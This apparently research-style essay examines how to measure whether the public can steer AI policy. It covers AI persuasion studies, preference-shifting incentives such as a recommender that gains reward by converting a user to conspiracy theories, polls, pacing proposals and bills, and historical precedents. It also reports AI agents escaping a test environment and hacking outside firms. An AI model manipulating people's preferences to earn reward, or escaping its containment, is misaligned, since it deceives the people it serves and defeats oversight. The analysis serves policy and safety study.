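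For now, the main limit on AI persuasion seems to be getting people to sit through it. But the experiment lasted only eight weeks. If covert argument kept adding 1 point every eight weeks and none of the effect faded, opinion would move about 6.5 points in a year. The evidence on fading makes that unlikely, but nobody has run the experiment for a year. The eight-week test also used argument about a policy that people already had views on. An AI system that influences which options people hear about could affect their wishes without arguing.

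An AI system might also change people's preferences without anyone intending it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he came to believe them. A system earns 100 points for showing Bob something he currently wants and loses 100 for showing him something he doesn't. It loses 100 points the first time it shows him the theories and earns 100 each time after that, so over three or more rounds the best strategy is to convert him. In the model of the parks, this is like a council that finds it cheaper to raise $c$ than to build parks.

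### Looking for the preferences that came first

One remedy is to use preferences recorded before people were exposed to the outcome or the persuader. To judge whether voters caused the street to close, we would use a poll from before the closure and ignore the 70% who want to keep it closed five years later. This deals with adaptation, if such a poll exists. But Page and colleagues noticed that pollsters tend to ask about a policy once it is already a lively topic. In their data, support fell by an average of 2.7 points between the first poll and the second, which they attributed to early publicity fading. A first poll may already reflect some of the persuasion we want to exclude.

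Old preferences can also be bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the start and keeps acting on that. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would have come to question them later. Similarly, residents who opposed closing the street because they expected shops to fail may have changed their minds when the shops did well. If we count only their first opinion, we treat their learning as manipulation.

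Another remedy is to look for a change in opinion that neither the government nor the outcome could have caused, and then track policy. But it is hard to find an event that affects policy *only* through opinion. A flood makes residents want better drains, but it also floods the town hall, which can affect policy directly. Page and colleagues also found that events had little effect on opinion by themselves, and suggested that events affect it through the interpretations of commentators and politicians. An outside shock may therefore reach the public only after the people whose influence we are trying to exclude have explained it.

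Researchers could create a clean shock to preferences by persuading people in randomly chosen towns, but the shift would fade. Even if a 13-point shift lasted a full year, a government that closed 6.5% of the gap each year would move only about 0.8 points, which would be hard to detect.

We could instead accept that people change their minds and count a change only if they would endorse how it came about. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. A resident who changed their mind after reading the traffic figures would probably endorse the process, but one who changed it because of invented figures would not if they knew the figures were false.

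People may not know when they have been misled. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. They instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. It shifted beliefs substantially in both directions, and the people it argued into the theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than the others did. They also came away trusting AI more. If asked whether they endorsed the conversation, many would presumably have said yes.

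Asking people before they are influenced gives a different answer. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a campaign had contacted them, and varied whether the contact came from a person or a chatbot and whether it tried to change their minds. People reacted more negatively to attempts at persuasion, and also to the use of AI. So people may object to a kind of influence in the abstract but be pleased with it once it has worked on them.

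It seems best to ask people about their preferences after the persuasion, once they have been told who instructed the system, what its aim was and which of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory, which suggests that people can reject a change once they know how it happened. Disclosure works less well for adaptation, because there is no false claim to correct when someone has got used to a quiet street.

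### No preference is free of influence

All three remedies seem to assume that people have underlying preferences that exist apart from the influence. But Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that the public has no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. Even the wording of a question can affect what people choose. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people are more willing to choose a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two contain the same information.

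One response is to choose a good procedure and report which one was used. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people answers questions, learns about the issue, discusses it in small groups and answers again. The second set of answers estimates what the public would think with a better chance to consider the matter. But the organisers choose the briefing materials and the options, and the result describes a hypothetical public. A government could follow the actual public's views closely and still differ from the poll's results, or the reverse.

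The objection is correct, but I don't think it makes measurement impossible. To find out whether residents influence the council, we need to know whether the council shaped their preferences, not whether anyone did. If residents want the street closed because their parents, teachers and an independent newspaper persuaded them, and the council then closes it, residents have influenced the council in the ordinary sense. If the council owns the newspaper, much of that influence is the council's own. The distinction is harder to draw when many people and institutions shape one another, and it would fail if the same AI systems advised the council, wrote the news and answered residents' questions.

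### Limits on how far a system may move people

Some researchers propose limiting the influence itself. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, such as the person's first preferences or their preferences at each moment. Every option either rewarded questionable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. One cautious rule allows only behaviour that is at least as good as inaction according to every preference the person might come to have. Inaction always passes this test, but much useful advice would fail it.

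Kanwal and Tran think that some influence is unavoidable and try to put a budget on it. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at time $t$ between the preferences we would expect a person to have with the AI system and the ones we would expect without it, or with some other baseline. They would require

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The budget $B$ depends on how long a shift lasts as well as its size. A shift of 2 points that lasted a year would use 24 points of the budget if we measured it every month. As written, $\delta$ limits the distance at any moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change, so a system could move someone all the way to the limit in one conversation.

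They would also require that people endorse the result at the end of the period. But the system may have shaped the preferences people use to judge the result, a weakness that Costello and colleagues' experiment revealed. They add a rule that a system must not increase the factual errors behind people's preferences. This looks more practical because it doesn't depend on the persuaded person noticing anything. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. The rule would not stop a system from choosing which true facts to mention.

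The budget also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since helping people might mean changing what they want. When measuring influence, a natural baseline is a group of people who don't use the system. Velez and colleagues compared their covert chatbot with an ordinary one, which isolates the effect of the hidden arguments but leaves out any effect that ordinary chatbots have. Measuring that effect would require a group of people who use no chatbot, but chatbots may still influence them indirectly, because their newspapers, friends and elected officials may all use one.

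## Could society act on a collective wish to halt or reverse AI deployment?

One way to measure how much influence people still have over AI is to ask what would happen if they came to want much less of it. That question is too vague to test as it stands, because if polls showed that most people worry about AI, a government could respond by funding more safety research, blocking one data center or switching off every chatbot.

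An exact version of this question needs to include whose wishes change, how they change, how long the change lasts and which outcome we measure. Suppose support among American adults for a particular law rises from 50% to 75% within a year and stays there for ten years, while opinion in other countries stays the same. We measure the outcome after two years and after ten, and compare it with what would have happened if support had stayed at 50%. The law could aim at three different outcomes.

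| Outcome | What stops | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Developers stop training models more capable than today's best | A few companies with very large data centers |
| Freeze on new uses | Nobody puts AI to a new use, but existing uses continue | Every firm, agency and school that might adopt AI |
| Removal | Organisations withdraw AI systems they already use | All current users, including people who run models on their own computers |

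A country might manage to halt AI training but fail completely to remove systems already deployed, so a single verdict on "halting AI" would hide the difference. The 25-point rise is also a severe test, because shifts that large were rare in the American polls that Page and Shapiro collected.

### What Americans want

The starting level of 50% is an assumption, because pollsters have mostly asked about the speed of AI and not about a specific law. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of 2,140 American adults interviewed on September 24–28 thought AI was developing too quickly. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow", as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

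Other questions produce quite different numbers. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published less than two weeks earlier, described a poll in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Opinion rarely moves 14 points in two weeks, so the gap probably comes from the wording and from who answered. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, the question was "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety got 76% and innovation 12%, but the question didn't mention what might have to be given up for safety.

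Some evidence concerns proposals closer to a training halt. In October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an earlier open letter, with over 50,000 signatories, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Neither the poll nor the letter covers removing systems that people already use.

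### What companies have done

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a halt.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was one of the signatories. In September, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined laws to slow development instead. One would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as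 an experiment. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

For the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The gain is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A waiting period does more because it applies to each new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to extend the estimates to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

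| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Olle Häggström, who had compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, wants development to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calls the 14-day offer inadequate.

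Even a long delay wouldn't show that the public had influenced Anthropic. Amodei's stated reasons include how fast AI has advanced since the summer, so the company may be acting for its own reasons, like the king who kept wine cheap because he liked it. We would have to ask whether Anthropic would have delayed training if 64% of Americans had thought AI was developing too slowly.

### What governments and voters have done

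President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. On September 29, six companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that relies on the industry to police itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the pact calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that Trump called it "morally binding".

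Congress has moved slowly, but its proposals have become stronger. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By September 17, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

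*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that existed by December 4. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a training halt. It would let a federal office set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in September 2028 if the bill became law in March 2027.

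The midterm elections in November 2026 made such a law more likely. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the next morning, Hashim (2026) expected a strong bill to pass in early 2027. But Trump can still veto it, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Hashim's early count gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and up to 261 House seats, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Public support could rise a lot without producing those votes.

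Voters had a more direct effect on data centers. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures about them (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*). Residents of Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter (Merchant 2026, *A generative election*). Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity.

This is the best evidence so far that people can restrict AI when they vote on it. But opponents are more likely to force a vote where they expect to win, and a company that can't build in one town may build in another. A ban on construction also doesn't switch off any system. Revell cites analysts who expected AI spending to stay high in 2027.

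It is less clear that AI decided who won the elections for office. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, while Hashim thinks AI didn't decide most people's votes. Both can be true, since a voter can care a great deal about data centers and vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

### Why a collective wish might fail

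Companies that want to slow down face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem and an exception, in which OpenAI paused its own model training in July after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. That was a brief response to a breach of its own security, which is much easier than falling behind competitors for years. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI laws have asked the companies to slow down together.

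Countries have the same problem, and a simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose American companies are $L$ months ahead of Chinese companies and stop for $D$ months, while the Chinese companies continue at the same speed. The Americans would then reach any given capability $D$ months late, but the Chinese would reach it $L$ months after the Americans' original date. The world as a whole therefore gets it later by

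$$\min(D, L).$$

If the US has a lead of 8 months and halts alone, a 6-month halt delays the capability by 6 months, and a 5-year halt delays it by only 8 months. The delay would be longer if Chinese companies depend on American models, and shorter if they responded to the halt by investing more. If both countries halt together, the capability is delayed by the full length of the halt, $D$. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead, so he would pause now and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

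Economic dependence mainly makes it harder to remove AI that is already in use. Suppose a town replaces its 20 planning officers with an AI system, and five years later the voters want people back. The council can switch the system off in a day, but it has to recruit and train 20 officers before it can approve another building. If that takes three years, many voters who dislike the system may still prefer to keep it. The longer a whole economy uses AI, the fewer people are left who can do the work without it.

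Governments can interrupt access to a particular AI system. After Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, the company blocked ChatGPT there from March 31 to April 28, 2023. But the block covered a single chatbot that had been public for only four months, so we can learn little from it about whether a society could manage without any AI.

These pressures can also reinforce one another, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. If a state gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits, restricting AI shrinks its budget, and companies can spend the same profits on campaigns to change the public's mind. A public that could overcome any one of these pressures might fail against all of them together.

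Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, so its developer can't recall it. A law could stop new releases, but copies already in circulation would remain. Even that law would be controversial. During a dispute over such models in summer 2026, Anthropic stated that it had never advocated a ban on them (Willison, 2026). The remaining copies are a serious obstacle to complete removal but a smaller one to a training halt, because old copies don't become more capable by themselves and training a much stronger model takes a great deal of computing power.

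### Technologies that societies restricted or gave up

People have overcome similar obstacles before.

| Technology | First warning or large protests | Main rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Germany | 1975 | Laws of 2002 and 2011 | Last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals (CFCs) | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Rich countries ended production by 1996, the rest by 2010, with small exceptions |
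| Cloning of human beings | 1997 | European protocol of 1998 and many national bans | No confirmed case |

Germany's phase-out of nuclear power shows how uneven a response to public wishes can be. A government that included the Greens passed a phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then took the oldest ones offline within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The country had only 17 reactors, which could not be hidden, and could get electricity from other sources. It also had a party that had campaigned on the issue for three decades. The public wanted the phase-out in 2011, but opinion had turned by the time the last reactors closed in April 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong and 34% thought it was right.

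The closest precedent for an international halt is the phase-out of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and governments signed a treaty 13 years later. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they were developing substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made it costly to keep producing alone, and a fund later helped poorer countries switch. Frontier AI also has few producers, but nobody has a safe substitute that can do the same job as a more capable model.

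Human cloning was the fastest case. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and eleven months later European governments opened for signature a protocol banning the cloning of people. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. Most people found the idea repugnant, the procedure was dangerous, and no industry or army depended on it. None of these conditions holds for AI once it is in wide use, so the cloning case is mostly evidence that society can stop a capability before anyone builds it.

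These are successes, so they are a biased sample. The campaign to freeze nuclear weapons in the early 1980s did not achieve a freeze. Polls found that most Americans supported one if the Soviet Union also agreed, voters in several states approved it in 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution in 1983. President Reagan opposed it, and the number of warheads worldwide kept rising until 1986. The case resembles frontier AI in an important way, because the American and Soviet governments both thought nuclear weapons decided which country was stronger.

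### How the choices change the verdict

The table applies each choice of measurement to the wish to halt AI. Only the evidence on data centers and voluntary audits comes from actual events, and the other verdicts are judgements based on the obstacles and precedents above.

| Choice | Version that suggests "responsive" | Version that suggests "unresponsive" |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Support rises to 75% or more and brings two thirds of Congress with it | Support rises by 5 points and the president vetoes the bill |
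| Range | Demands already on the agenda, such as audits and local bans on data centers | A ten-year training halt, or the removal of AI from most workplaces |
| Correlation across countries | Americans, Chinese and others change their minds together | Only Americans do, so the delay can't exceed their lead |
| Time horizon | Ten years or more, if a halt is still possible by then | Two years, before most measures have had much effect |
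| Persuasion | Support stays at 75% | Campaigns and daily use bring support back down |

The choices also affect one another. A halt that several countries agree on probably needs a long horizon, because it took 13 years to get from the warning about CFCs to a treaty. But a long horizon gives campaigns more time to change people's minds and the economy more time to become dependent on AI. AI could also remove the option of a halt before society responds, as with the town that was due to lose control of its street.

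Suppose persuasion moves support a fifth of the remaining way back to 50% each year. Support falls from 75% to 70% after one year, 66% after two and 58% after five. If politicians keep the halt only while at least 60% support it, the halt lasts about four years. Persuasion can also work in the other direction. According to Gage's figures, groups that wanted limits on AI spent $44.4 million on the midterms and groups aligned with the industry spent $27.9 million, so campaigns may have produced some of the present wish for a slowdown.

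The fairest single test seems to be to suppose a large rise in support for a training halt in several countries at once, and to measure the effect every year for ten years. This requires a forecast of what governments would do, which can only be rough given the precedents. Removing AI already in use would need a separate test. A rapid halt seems possible after a disaster if a law is already in place, as in Germany in 2011. The freeze campaign suggests that without a disaster or an agreement between the leading countries, even a large majority could fail to get a halt.

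### Divided wishes or weak influence

Somebody could object that governments haven't halted AI because people don't want them to, and the polls give this some support. About half of the adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer thought the same about competing with China. People may also think AI is developing too fast without wanting to give anything up.

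Suppose, as an invented breakdown, that the 64% of people who think AI is developing too fast consist of 20% who would support a national halt even if China continued, 28% who would support one only if China stopped too, and 16% who want more caution but no halt. Then 20% support a halt by the United States alone and 48% support a joint one. Neither has a majority, so a government that imposes no halt is following public opinion.

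The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat today's inaction as proof that people lack influence. It isn't evidence that they have influence either, since a government that ignored them would also have done nothing. The two explanations differ in what would happen if opinion changed. Suppose the share who think AI is developing too fast rises to 84%, split in the same proportions. Then 63% support a joint halt, but only 26% support an American halt. Congress can't stop Chinese companies, so no national vote can deliver the halt that most people want.

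Whether this counts as weak influence depends on whether we treat "only if China stops too" as part of what people want or as a limit on what they can get. If it is part of what they want, the government is right not to halt alone. But a majority still wants a joint halt that it cannot directly bring about, and people in China may be in the same position. The government can respond only by negotiating. The White House has already agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If regular polls that stated the costs of a joint halt showed support rising by 15 points, and the government still did not attempt a deal, divided preferences would no longer explain its inaction.
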